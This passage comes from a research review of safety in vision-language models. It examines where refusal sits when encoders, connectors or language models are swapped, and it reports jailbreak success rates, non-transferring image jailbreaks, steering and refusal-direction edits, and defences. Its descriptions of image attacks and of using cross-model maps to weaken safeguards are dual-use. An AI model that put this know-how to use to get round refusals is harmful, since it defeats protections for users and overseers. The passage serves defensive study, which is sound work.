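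This is a measured version of what the two-number model illustrated. Suppose a specification for encoders and connectors covers the objects in a picture but not whether the picture is harmful. Two encoders that meet it could both represent harm accurately, yet a detector trained with one might be useless with the other. To preserve safety, the specification would need to cover harm explicitly, with labelled examples of each type of harm.

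Even then, a shared meaning might not be enough against an attacker. In an experiment with a different task, Bagheri altered the part of the vectors that a public decoder ignores. The decoded meaning barely changed, but the receiving network's average error rose from 0.0085 to 0.0266. Bagheri made these changes at random and did not test vectors designed to cause harm. An attacker might find changes with a much larger effect, so checking the decoded meaning would not be a sufficient safety test.

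Performance also depends on which layer is used for the handover. When Bagheri used the same numbered layer in a deeper network, the recovery score (where 1 is normal performance) fell to 0.685 on average and 0.190 in the worst case. Choosing the layer that served the same function restored reliable performance. A connector specification would therefore need to identify a layer by its stage of processing, not just by a position such as "next-to-last".

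### From picture labels to refusals

These results apply most directly to a detector defence, which is an image classifier with harmful categories and can lose accuracy through any of the failures above. The results also apply to an invariance defence, which aims to keep outputs stable under attack. Ordinary training removed that kind of stability in the self-stitched robust network.

Each picture in CIFAR-10 has one correct label, but whether a language model should refuse depends on both the picture and the request. A photograph of a knife is harmless with a question about cooking, but may not be with a question about a neighbour. Even if a stitched classifier recognized the knife perfectly, that would not be evidence of how a language model would respond to either question.

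Average accuracy is also a poor measure of rare failures. Suppose 1% of pictures are harmful, and a refitted system misjudges all of them but is otherwise unchanged. Its accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. Bansal and colleagues counted networks with penalties of up to 3% as closely matched, so a stitch could meet their standard despite a complete loss of safety.

A stitching experiment on refusal itself would be feasible with existing methods. A developer could place a small layer between a new encoder and a defended connector, train the layer by matching the language model's final features, and count harmful answers to attacks remade for the new system. The experiment would need a self-stitch control, in which the developer keeps the old encoder, inserts the same layer, trains it on the same data and repeats the attacks. If the defence failed there too, adding and training the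 layer would be the cause, and a more compatible encoder would not help.

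## Where refusal sits once images are attached

A stitched network can lose robustness while staying accurate, and a multimodal model can likewise still describe images after it stops refusing harmful requests. Predicting how replacing the encoder or language model will affect refusals requires some idea of which part of the model produces them. If the connector itself produces them, a developer might be able to transfer that safety to a new model by moving the connector. If the connector only converts images into a form that triggers the language model's refusals, the protection depends on the language model and on how well the connector fits it.

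### Two ways to locate a behaviour

Researchers usually look for refusal inside a language model in one of two ways. Some look for the layers involved: they change certain layers, or freeze them while the rest of the model trains, and check what happens to refusal. Others look for a direction, like the refusal direction r in the worked example. They take the typical difference between the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests, and check whether strengthening or weakening it changes how often the model refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) attributes refusal to one such direction, although later work found that refusal needs more than one.

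Neither disabling part of a model nor steering it can prove that refusal sits only in that part. Suppose a model refuses when a + b exceeds 1, where the early layers supply a, the late layers supply b, and a harmful request makes each equal to 0.6. Disabling either set of layers leaves 0.6 and stops the refusal, so one researcher could locate refusal in the early layers and another in the late ones. If the threshold were 0.5, the model would still refuse with either set disabled, and both researchers might conclude that their layers played no role. With the original threshold, steering the model by adding 1.1 to a would make it refuse everything, even though a doesn't normally cause refusals by itself. In a multimodal model, a could come from the connector and b from the language model.

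### What training on images does to the safety layers

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Seongyun Lee and colleagues used the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to train Llama-2-chat-7B to accept images. On two text-only benchmarks, SorryBench and WildJailbreak, the attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On three benchmarks with images, including MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, it averaged 96.2%. Harmful training examples are an unlikely cause, because the researchers had filtered unsafe text and images out of the data. The model's average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% before and after training, so the training damaged refusal far more than other abilities.

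Earlier work by Li and colleagues had identified layers 6 to 14 as "safety layers", which matter most for recognizing and declining harmful requests. Seongyun Lee and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors for harmful questions before and after the image training. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in the safety layers and about 0.2 in the deepest ones. They then repeated the training with different groups of layers frozen:

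| Frozen layers | Text attacks | Attacks with images | Accuracy on ordinary image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

The unfrozen model's attack rates differ slightly from those in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain why. Only freezing the safety layers helped, even though the deepest layers had changed more, so how much a layer changes is a poor guide to its role in refusal. With Vicuna as the language model, freezing the same layers lowered the rate for text attacks from 58.7% to 47.6%, and for attacks with images from 97.3% to 93.7%.

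The frozen layers kept their original weights, yet text attacks still succeeded about four times as often as against the original language model. The layers before and after them had changed, and keeping the safety layers intact is evidently not enough if the other layers no longer work with them. Freezing helped much less with images. Seongyun Lee and colleagues attribute this to the original safety training, which covered only text.

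Their experiments with safety training show that a model can refuse most attacks that use images and still comply with many text attacks. When they mixed VLGuard's safety examples into the image training, the attack success rate fell to 3.1% with images but was still 44.8% with text. Training on VLGuard after the image training brought both rates below 1%, but the model then refused 73.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Averaging that model's weights with those of a more capable version kept both attack rates below 1% and restored most of the lost ability. The connector and the language model both changed during this training, so the results don't show which of them learned to refuse image attacks.

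### The same weakness in newer models

Some newer open models refuse much more often. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates on FigStep, without added defences, of 42.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 35.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 12.6% for Qwen3-VL. On MM-SafetyBench the rates were 37.6%, 15.1% and 2.7%.

Some of the difference between text and images remains inside these models. Zeng and colleagues took the internal vectors of both Qwen models from just before they began to answer, and plotted them for 200 harmful and 200 harmless inputs. The two groups were clearly separate, but inputs with harmful content in the picture lay closer to the harmless group than inputs with harmful text and a blank picture did. The separation between the groups may partly reflect style, because the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet and the harmful ones from a single category of MM-SafetyBench,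 and the two sets differ in style too.

Shifting the internal vectors of inputs classified as harmful, without changing the weights, cut the attack success rate on generated harmful pictures from 23.0% to 4.1% for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 38.7% to 38.3% for LLaVA-1.5. This may be because Qwen2.5-VL had a stronger refusal to restore, though the shift may also suit that model better.

### The distance between image and text vectors

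If pictures fail to set off refusal because their vectors differ too much from text, models with a larger difference should be less safe. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested this prediction. They used a measure of the gap that adds up the difference between image and text vectors over all the language model's layers:

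gap = log Σₖ FID(image vectors at layer k, text vectors at layer k)

FID compares the average position and the spread of two sets of vectors. Yang and colleagues measured the gap on 100 picture-prompt pairs, then measured safety with 750 harmful prompts from the HADES benchmark, each with a related picture from the web.

The gap after connector pretraining correlated at 0.78 with the finished model's rate of unsafe answers, and the gap after the second training stage correlated at 0.71. The two gaps correlated at 0.93 with each other, so a model with a large gap after the first stage usually still had one after the second. This is the main evidence that a choice made in connector training predicts later safety.

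The correlation between the gap and safety comes from only five models by Yang and colleagues' count, and several of those were versions of LLaVA, some of which shared a pretrained connector. Even with five independent models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. The models also differed in size and training data, either of which could affect both the gap and safety.

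The proposed remedy is better evidence, because it changes the gap deliberately. During connector pretraining, Yang and colleagues added a penalty equal to the average squared distance between every image vector v and every caption vector t at the language model's input. They scaled it to match the size of the ordinary captioning loss. The penalty has a simple decomposition:

average |v − t|² = |v̄ − t̄|² + spread(v) + spread(t)

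Here v̄ and t̄ are the average image and text vectors, and spread means the average squared distance of a set of vectors from its own average. The language model is frozen at this stage, so the text vectors can't move, and the penalty pulls the image vectors towards the text average and towards each other. At the penalty's minimum, every patch of every picture with the same caption would have the same vector, and only the captioning loss prevents that. This may explain why accuracy on questions about written words fell from 58.2% to 55.6%, while the average over ten ordinary tests fell only from 49.6 to 48.5.

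Yang and colleagues trained three models with the penalty. The table gives attack success rates without and with it:

| Model | Average | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.4% → 44.8% | 59.0% → 58.8% |
| ShareGPT4V | 39.5% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 35.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.4% → 30.1% | – |

MiniGPT-4's average covers only HADES, because the retrained model couldn't follow the instructions in the other tests. ShareGPT4V has the same architecture as LLaVA, while MiniGPT-4 has a Q-Former, so the method worked with two kinds of connector, with retraining each time.

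The penalty used no safety data, so the connector had no examples from which to learn what is dangerous. This supports the view that the penalty made the language model's existing refusal easier to trigger. But the penalty closed only about 15% of the safety gap between LLaVA and its language model, Vicuna, which gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of the requests when it received them as text.

Reducing the gap between image and text vectors worked less well at later layers than at the input. On HADES pictures from the web, applying the penalty at the input lowered LLaVA's attack rate from 68.3% to 52.0%, while applying it at the first three layers or the last layer left the rate at about 63%. On another set of HADES pictures, applying it at those layers was slightly worse than using no penalty. The gap at the input seems to matter, but reducing it at an arbitrary layer doesn't restore refusal.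 *VLM-Guard* (2025) also connects the gap to safety, although its visual check used only a blank image.

### A bias that appears with any picture

Attaching a picture with no content can also change how a language model behaves. Han, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, recorded a model's last-layer vector for the same text with and without a blank image, and took the difference:

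d = h(text, blank image) − h(text)

They did this for 1,260 inputs from safety tests and 1,260 from ordinary tests. The main directions of the differences in the two sets had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, far above the value of about 0.016 typical of unrelated directions. Han and colleagues call this shift a modality-induced bias and attribute it to poor coupling between the encoder and the language model.

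Strengthening the bias in LLaVA-1.6-7B made it follow harmful requests more often. It also made the model worse at ordinary yes-or-no questions, where the rate at which it wrongly answered "no" rose from 15% to as much as 100%. Random noise of the same size did much less damage, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

Han and colleagues then removed the bias by subtracting the part of h that lies along 32 directions estimated from such differences. If the columns of V are those directions, the corrected vector is

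h′ = h − VVᵀh

The attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 38.9% to 5.1%, and the score on MM-Vet rose from 41.9 to 44.0. The paper also reports improvements in LLaVA-1.6-13B, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and InstructBLIP, with directions estimated separately for each model.

One of their control experiments weakens the claim that a single bias harms both safety and ordinary ability. Directions estimated only from ordinary questions lowered the attack success rate from 38.6% to 36.5%, while those estimated only from MM-SafetyBench lowered it to 7.1%. If the same bias were responsible, directions from ordinary questions should have lowered the rate nearly as much. The safety improvement seems to depend on something more specific to harmful requests.

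The measurement may also overstate how well the method works. Han and colleagues stopped the corrected model's answer whenever it produced a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a model that apologized and then complied would count as safe. The correction helped little against images with optimized pixel perturbations, lowering one toxicity measure from 82.3 to 78.1.

Poor coupling remains a possible explanation for the bias, but they didn't test it directly. They didn't replace the encoder, connector or language model, and their correction acts in the language model's last layer, far from the connector. A blank image also makes the input longer and moves the model into a format it learned during image training. A researcher could test the coupling explanation by attaching several connectors to the same frozen language model and checking whether the bias changes with the connector.

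### Adding a risk signal after the connector

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, asked whether the weakness comes from the language model or from the connector that joins it to the encoder. At each layer of Qwen2-VL, they measured how closely the image vectors matched the language model's own vectors for words such as "violence", "illegal" and "weapons". The match was weaker in attacks that succeeded than in attacks the model refused. They conclude that the language model can recognize dangerous content, but that the connector places harmful images too far from the relevant words.

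Their layer-by-layer results don't fit that conclusion well. Successful and failed attacks differed only slightly in the early layers, and the difference grew with depth. If the connector had put the pictures from successful attacks in the wrong place, the difference should have been clear as soon as the vectors entered the language model. The pattern is at least as consistent with the language model losing the signal during its own processing. The paper also shows no direct comparison with the same requests in a text-only model, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

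The defence finds the image vectors that most resemble the risk words and adds a little of those words' vectors to them at the language model's input. Changing 0.5% to 1% of the image vectors was enough, with no change to the weights. On MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.6-7B fell from 49.4% to 3.6%. For Qwen2-VL, it fell from 49.4% to 4.7% according to the paper's table, although the text gives the final rate as 0%. Scores on ordinary tests barely changed.

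This suggests that a stronger signal in the connector's output can be enough to trigger refusal. But Wang, Chen and colleagues also gave every model a system prompt that listed six kinds of unsafe content, with an instruction to refuse them. The added vectors may have helped the models match a picture to that list, in which case part of the refusal came from the prompt rather than from the language model's safety training. The risk words also came from the benchmarks' categories, so the defence might work less well on harms outside those categories.

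### Why image attacks rarely transfer

Attacks are another way to study how closely the parts fit together. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024; ICLR 2025). They made images that caused a model to comply with many different harmful requests, then tried them on other models. The images always worked on the models they were made for and almost never on any other. Sharing an encoder or a language model made no noticeable difference to transfer, and neither did the language model's safety training.

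Images transferred only between very closely related models. They transferred partly between models that started from identical parts and trained on overlapping data, and between a model and later versions of itself, though the effect faded as training continued. Attackers did better when they had access to many models closely related to the target. But an image made for a model trained in one stage failed on a version that started from the same parts and was trained in LLaVA's usual two stages, where the connector trains alone first. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a sign that how image features enter the language model is critical.

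On this evidence, whether a particular image attack works depends on the trained combination, not on the encoder or the language model alone. Vulnerability in general doesn't appear to depend on the combination, because every model attacked directly failed.

The transfer may also have failed for a simpler reason. An image has far more possible settings than the short text strings that do transfer between language models, so the search may find one of many possible solutions that happens to suit only one model. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this possibility and say that a different method might find images that transfer.

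Their result can be reconciled with the finding that pictures made to attack OpenFlamingo also ruined LLaVA's captions, even though the two systems share only an encoder. The attacks have different goals. To ruin a caption, a perturbation only has to destroy the encoder's information about the picture, which affects any language model that uses that encoder. To get a harmful answer, it has to move a particular language model into a particular state, so sharing an encoder helps much less.

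A defence may be less specific to one model than an attack is. Safety training adjusts a connector using thousands of pictures, while an attacker adjusts an image to one model or a small group of models. So when an attack fails to transfer to another model, that doesn't prove safety training would fail to transfer too. It is still a reason to be cautious about signal defences, which also depend on how one particular language model responds.

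### Safety in the connector or access to refusal

Q-MLLM's detector clearly provides safety of its own, while SafeVLM's added parts rely on the language model to refuse. An invariance defence is harder to classify, but most of the evidence suggests that the connector only provides access to the language model's refusal. Yang and colleagues improved safety by training connectors on ordinary captions, and Wang, Chen and colleagues improved it by adding the language model's own word vectors to the connector's output. Bachu and colleagues found that refusals disappeared when the same connector received features from a different encoder layer. In ProEAT's ablation on Bunny, nearly nine tenths of the improvement remained without the connector step.

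If this view is right, how well the language model refuses harmful text should roughly limit how safe a better connector can make the whole system. The results of Yang and colleagues fit this. Without pictures, Vicuna gave unsafe answers to 26.1% of HADES prompts, 2.6% of MM-SafetyBench prompts and 0.5% of FigStep prompts. Yang and colleagues combined their penalty with robust encoders and with another defence, but no combination scored below these text-only rates. The closest result was 29.1%, on perturbed HADES pictures.

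A connector could instead make a language model more cautious than it is with text alone. The image results in *SPA-VL* suggest that a connector may learn something useful about harmful pictures. If its output acts like an instruction in the prompt, as Lee and colleagues argued for GLM-5.2, it could also learn to produce an instruction to refuse. That instruction might still work with a closely related language model, but nobody has measured this for a safety-trained connector.

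A developer could test the two views with a pair of language models fine-tuned from the same base, one with refusal training and one without. The developer would attach the defended connector to each model, then an ordinary one, keeping all weights frozen. If the defended connector lowered the attack success rate by a similar amount in both models, it would hold some safety of its own. If it helped only the model with refusal training, it would mainly be providing access to that training. All four combinations would also have to pass the usual check on ordinary pictures.

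## Changing the language model: safety carried as captions, labels or vectors

Researchers have not moved a safety-trained connector between language models, but they have moved other safety signals in the form of captions, training labels and steering vectors. The captions describe pictures, but the labels and vectors come from work on text-only models, so those two are indirect evidence about connectors.

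### Why any language model can read text

A language model turns tokens into vectors with its own table, and training on text fits its later layers to that table. If w is a written caption and e is the old model's table, the old model computes L(e(w), t). A new model with its own table e′ computes L′(e′(w), t). The caption is the same, so the developer does not have to fit anything.

A connector's output does not pass through that table. After a swap, L′ receives the vectors C(E(x)), which only L was trained to use. *VPGTrans* reports that reusing a visual module trained with one language model speeds up training with another, but the new combination still needs training.

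Text also suits safety because developers mostly use text to teach models to refuse. A written description of a dangerous picture is closer than image vectors are to the requests a model learned to refuse. ECSO, a 2024 defence, therefore replaces a risky picture with a description.

Captions lose image detail. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token can convey about 17 bits, so a 100-token caption holds at most about 215 bytes. Q-MLLM's patch codebook, which already discards a lot of detail, allows about 1,000 bytes.

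### Captions that another model reads

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCap*, trained small Qwen3.5 vision-language models to write a caption before answering. For each picture and question, the model produces eight attempts, each with a caption and an answer, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. One part of the score only checks the format. The other two are

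answer reward = u × 0.35ʰ

caption reward = g × d

A judge model rates the answer's usefulness and risk, each from 0 to 5. A fully useful and safe answer earns 5. One point of risk reduces that to 1.75, which is less than a safe answer with a usefulness of 2 earns. A refusal that ignores the question earns nothing, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

For the caption reward, a frozen text-only model, Qwen3-4B, answers the same question from the caption alone. The judge sets g to 1 if the two answers agree on whether the situation is safe, and to 0 otherwise. It also rates the caption's detail, d, from 0 to 5. Neither the judge nor Qwen3-4B receives the picture, so the reward can't detect a false caption. The answers can also agree because both overlook a danger, provided neither gives unsafe advice. Ma and colleagues checked attempts by hand during training and found no systematic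 false descriptions.

The trained models were usually safest when they wrote the caption and then answered the question themselves. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the average over five safety tests rose from 40.43 to 59.39 (higher is safer), while the average over six ordinary tests stayed at about 53. That gain belongs to the trained model and can't be moved to another one. The captions can be, and Ma and colleagues gave the same set to a second reader, Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training:

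| Captions from Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Reader | Safety | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Qwen3-4B | 42.80 | 44.29 |
| After training | Qwen3-4B | 39.62 | 45.14 |
| After training | Qwen3-14B | 44.34 | 43.77 |
| Before training | Qwen3-14B | not reported | not reported |

This result measures transfer, since the captions stayed the same and Qwen3-14B had no extra training. Safety improved on all five tests. Ma and colleagues conclude that the captions aren't tailored to the reader used in training, which is a fair interpretation. But with that row missing, the 4.72-point gain could come entirely from the larger reader. With the original reader, SafeCap's training had lowered safety by about 3 points, so there was no visible advantage to carry over. Both readers also belong to the Qwen3 family, and a reader from another family might respond differently.

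The fall in ordinary ability comes from one test, MMVP, which depends on fine visual distinctions. Its score dropped from 32.67 to 16.00, while the average of the other five tests rose from about 48 to 49. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to how Qwen3-14B answers.

The MMVP results also show how much a caption can leave out. The trained model scored 60.67 with the picture, but Qwen3-4B scored only 32.67 from the trained model's captions. Some of that difference may reflect Qwen3-4B's own ability. Still, a system that passes on only captions would be a poor choice wherever safety depends on a small detail, such as the label on a bottle.

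### How much depends on the reader

Before any SafeCap training, Ma and colleagues measured how safe four Qwen3.5 models were when they answered directly, and how safe Qwen3-4B was when it answered from their captions:

| Model | Answers directly | Qwen3-4B answers from its captions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 35.04 | 38.84 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 38.31 | 42.80 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.22 | 38.74 |
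| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.00 | 39.37 |

The direct scores span 22 points, while the caption scores span only 4. Letting Qwen3-4B make the decision helped the two base models and hurt the two instruction-tuned ones. The deciding model's own tendency to refuse therefore seems to matter much more than which model wrote the caption. This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' test of written safety instructions, in which harmful answers clearly fell in only two of five models.

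In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the user asked for steps to buy the object in one picture from the website in another. Before training, the model's caption already described a pistol and a site resembling a market for illicit goods, yet the model still listed eleven steps. After training, the caption contained much the same information, but the model refused and described the legal route instead.

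The ablations fit this example. When the model wrote both the caption and the answer, removing the answer reward lowered safety by 6.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for removing the caption reward.

Captioning can also make a system look safer than it is. The untrained Qwen3.5-2B-Base did well on FigStep when it had to write a caption first, often because it described the empty numbered list in the picture instead of filling it in. After training, 81 of its 500 answers changed from safe to harmful. In 66 of those cases, the earlier answer had only described the blank list, so the apparent loss of safety was mostly due to the model starting to do the task.

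### Labels that belong to the text

A developer can also keep the training labels and use them to train a new safety system. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predict, Don't React* with StreamGuard, a guard (a separate classifier) that monitors a language model's answer as it appears and predicts whether the unfinished answer is likely to become harmful.

To label an unfinished answer, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models write four continuations each. An existing guard then scored the 16 completed answers from 0 to 1, and the label is the average score:

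label = (1/16) × sum of the 16 scores

If 12 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the label is 0.75. The opening "The" would normally get a low label even if the actual answer was harmful, because most continuations of it are harmless.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, an earlier guard, learns to find the token at which an answer first becomes unsafe. That kind of label is a position, such as the 37th token, and a different tokenizer would put a different piece of text there. StreamGuard's labels avoid the problem because each one belongs to a stretch of text. Kavumba and colleagues first used their labels with Llama 3's own token positions, then converted the positions to text and trained guards based on Gemma 3 and Qwen3:

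| Guard | Labels | Harmful requests, F1 | Harmful answers, F1 | Unsafe answers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | native | 86.4 | 80.2 | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | transferred | 79.9 | 75.3 | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | transferred | 85.1 | 81.3 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | transferred | 82.3 | 79.4 | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | transferred | 85.8 | 80.1 | 3.9% | 8.2% |

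F1 combines how many harmful items a guard catches with how often its warnings are correct. The false alarms come from harmless answers that use the same kind of language as unsafe ones.

The one-billion-parameter Gemma guard did about as well as the Llama guard of that size, slightly worse on requests and slightly better on answers. But Kavumba and colleagues don't report a Gemma or Qwen guard trained with labels at its own token positions. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of transferring the labels from differences between the language models, and the conversion could have lowered the scores by a few points or not at all.

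Only the labels transferred between models, and each guard was trained separately, so this evidence comes from retraining on a new model. The test of the Qwen guards is also weaker because Qwen2.5 models wrote half of the continuations and a Qwen guard scored them all.

The labels also depend on which models write the continuations. In one experiment, an 8B Llama guard flagged 93.8% of unsafe answers in time when its labels were based only on Llama 3 8B's continuations, and 85.9% when they were based only on Qwen2.5 7B's.

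The equivalent for a connector defence would be to attach each label to a picture, as SafeVLM already does with its risk categories and Q-MLLM does with its 850 calibration pictures. These labels would remain valid with any encoder or language model, unlike the labels on Q-MLLM's codebook entries. A developer who expects to replace parts of a model should therefore keep the labelled pictures as well as the trained weights.

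### Vectors borrowed from another model

*Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) moves a signal that is much closer to a connector's output. Its method, ROSI, strengthens refusal in a text-only language model by editing the model's weights. ROSI starts from a safety vector, s, a refusal direction computed from 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and scaled to length 1.

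ROSI then changes every weight matrix W that adds to the model's internal vectors. If m is the average of W's rows and α sets the strength of the edit, the new matrix is W + αsmᵀ. For an input z, its output is

(W + αsmᵀ)z = Wz + α(m · z)s

The layer's usual output therefore shifts along s by an amount that depends on the input. The edit needs no training.

A borrowed vector must have the same width as the model that receives it. Abu Shairah and colleagues found one suitable pair, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, and tried each model's vector in both. These are attack success rates, so lower is safer:

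| Model | Safety vector | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 32.3% | 7.2% | 12.1% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | its own | 5.0% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | from 32B | 5.0% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 42.0% | 18.4% | 14.8% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | its own | 21.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | from 14B | 28.7% | 12.5% | 11.9% | 76.9% |

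The borrowed vectors worked without any fitting, so these results measure transfer directly. In the larger model, the borrowed vector gave 60% to 95% of the improvement that the model's own vector gave. In the smaller model, the borrowed vector matched or beat the model's own on every test. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the 32B model may have learned a clearer representation of safety. However, neither vector made the 32B model safe, since more than 70% of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked.

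Accuracy on six ordinary tests barely changed. The largest fall with a borrowed vector was about two points, and the model's own vector caused a similar fall on the same test. But the transfer experiment has no results for harmless requests, so an increase in needless refusals could have gone unnoticed.

The experiment also lacks a control with a random vector of the same strength, which would show whether the vector's direction matters. Another experiment by Abu Shairah and colleagues partly addresses this. They computed vectors with and without a safety instruction in the prompt for four Dolphin models, which developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety rules. The vectors computed with the instruction increased refusals of harmful requests in all four models. Those computed without it reduced refusals in three, although in one of the three they still made jailbreaks less successful. The direction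 evidently matters, but a random control would be a cleaner test of the borrowed vectors.

### Why the borrowed vectors worked

In the worked example, a cue written for one language model had almost no effect on an unrelated one, because the two refusal directions were nearly perpendicular. The Qwen2.5 models belong to the same family, which probably explains the better result. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* compared models of different sizes within three families. In GPT-2 and Llama 3, the positions of token vectors relative to one another were usually similar across models. The similarity was low in Gemma 2, so belonging to the same family doesn't guarantee it, and the study didn't include Qwen.

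A similar arrangement isn't enough by itself, because two models can share one and still differ by a rotation, which ROSI didn't correct for. So the two Qwen models' coordinates must align to some extent, unless the edit works for a reason unrelated to the vector's direction. The cosine between the two safety vectors would help show which explanation is right, but Abu Shairah and colleagues don't report it.

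If the coordinates don't match, the developer has to fit a map. The Llama 3 study fitted the map from the worked example to the output vectors of 100,000 tokens, and tested it on refusal and other behaviours. Its refusal test is only loosely related to safety, because "refusal" there means declining to give a personal belief, for example on whether there is a God.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of less closely related models. It uses seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with a separate map trained for each of the 42 ordered pairs on about 1,000 conversations. Each layer of the receiving model draws on several layers of the other model, in proportions that depend on the input.

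They then applied a detector of false answers, trained on one model, to another model's vectors after mapping. It scored between 0.66 and 0.69 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With simpler linear maps between single layers, it scored about 0.60. Some of the signal survived the mapping, but a safety detector with scores like these would make many mistakes. The same maps also transferred steering vectors that affect refusal, and Sudakov and colleagues warn that people could use the technique to weaken safeguards.

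A vector can fail to transfer between models that work differently. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) took a refusal direction from a model that fills in masked words over several steps. The direction worked across English and Chinese prompts within that type of model but had no measurable effect outside it. ROSI's vectors also worked across English and Arabic. Vectors seem to transfer more easily between request languages than between models.

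When the safety vector is added also matters if the developer plans to train the new language model on images. Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ordinary text instructions, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.8% to 82.7%. Adding the vector after fine-tuning raised the rate only to 85.5%, but adding it before kept the rate at 98.6%. In a LLaVA-style system, the equivalent would be to add the vector before the second training stage, but nobody has tested this with images.

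### A connector that outputs a mixture of words

Liao and colleagues' connector, LangBridge, combines features of text and vectors. It outputs weights on common words, so a large weight on "weapon" still refers to "weapon" after the language model changes. The shared vocabulary already provides an interface, whereas Bagheri's networks needed one specified before training. LangBridge also produces a separate set of weights for each image patch, so it can preserve much more visual detail than a short caption.

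Liao and colleagues trained this connector with Qwen2-0.5B, then moved it to Llama-3-8B. After fine-tuning, the new system scored 87.5 on POPE and 56.7 on questions about written words. An ordinary connector trained for Llama-3-8B from the start scored 87.1 and 55.7. These results apply to a retrained system, and they measure only ordinary ability, not safety.

A signal defence could use the same format by putting extra weight on words such as "dangerous" or "illegal" when a picture is risky. Wang, Chen and colleagues' results with risk-word vectors make this plausible, although their system prompt may explain part of those results. A new language model might recognize the words as well as the original did and still answer the request.

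## Inputs that do not pass through the defended connector

Swapping the encoder or language model can remove a connector's protection, but harmful input can also reach the language model without passing through the connector. Routes that bypass the connector exist in the original system, and a developer can create more by adding a second encoder or support for speech.

A model that accepts text t, a picture x and a recording a might compute

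y = L(t, C₁(E₁(x)), C₂(E₂(x)), C₃(E₃(a)))

with two encoders for the picture and one for the sound. If safety training changed only C₁, the other three inputs reach the language model exactly as before. Their effect then depends on the language model and any other safeguards.

### Five paths and what each defence covers

The entries in this table follow from the three designs and are not measurements:

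| Path to the language model | Invariance defence | Detector defence | Signal defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | no | no | no |
| Second encoder for the same picture | no | yes, if a rejection stops the whole request | partly |
| Speech with its own connector | no | no | no |
| Cross-attention that bypasses the connector | no | yes, on the same condition | partly |
| Original projector beside a safety one | no | yes, on the same condition | partly |

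A detector needs to receive the picture by only one route, because a rejection applies whatever other routes the picture takes. An invariance defence has to cover every route. A signal defence is an intermediate case. In SafeVLM, for example, the original projector still passes on the whole picture, so the language model receives both the warning and the content it warns about.

Cross-attention can be the hardest path to defend, because the picture may enter the language model at many layers. Lu and colleagues mention CogVLM, which has visual modules inside the attention and feedforward layers, and models based on Flamingo. If all these layers use the same set of image vectors, a developer can put the defence just before that set. Otherwise the encoder is a better place, since every route starts there. Defending the encoder with FARE did help OpenFlamingo. The papers on SafeVLM, ProEAT and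 Q-MLLM give no results for such models.

### Typed text

In their main comparison, Lu and colleagues included defences that act on only one kind of input. These are attack success rates for LLaVA on JailBreakV-28K, with the last column averaging FigStep and query-relevant pictures:

| Defence | What it changes | Logic attacks | Persuasion attacks | Template attacks | Picture attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
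| None | – | 64% | 25% | 69% | 34% |
| Robust encoder | encoder | 68% | 28% | 64% | 29.5% |
| PAT | text added to the prompt | 36% | 11% | 64% | 31% |
| BlueSuffix | text and picture, before the model receives them | 21% | 5% | 65% | 5% |
| VLGuard | model weights, by safety training | 5% | 1% | 50% | 0% |
| ProEAT | connector and language model | 0% | 1% | 8% | 9% |

Overall, the robust encoder did not protect against the text attacks. The average of the three rates was 52.7% without it and 53.3% with it. In Bunny the average rose from 25.3% to 27.0%, and in mPLUG-Owl2 it fell from 51.3% to 47.7%. Without repeated runs, such small changes in either direction could easily be due to chance.

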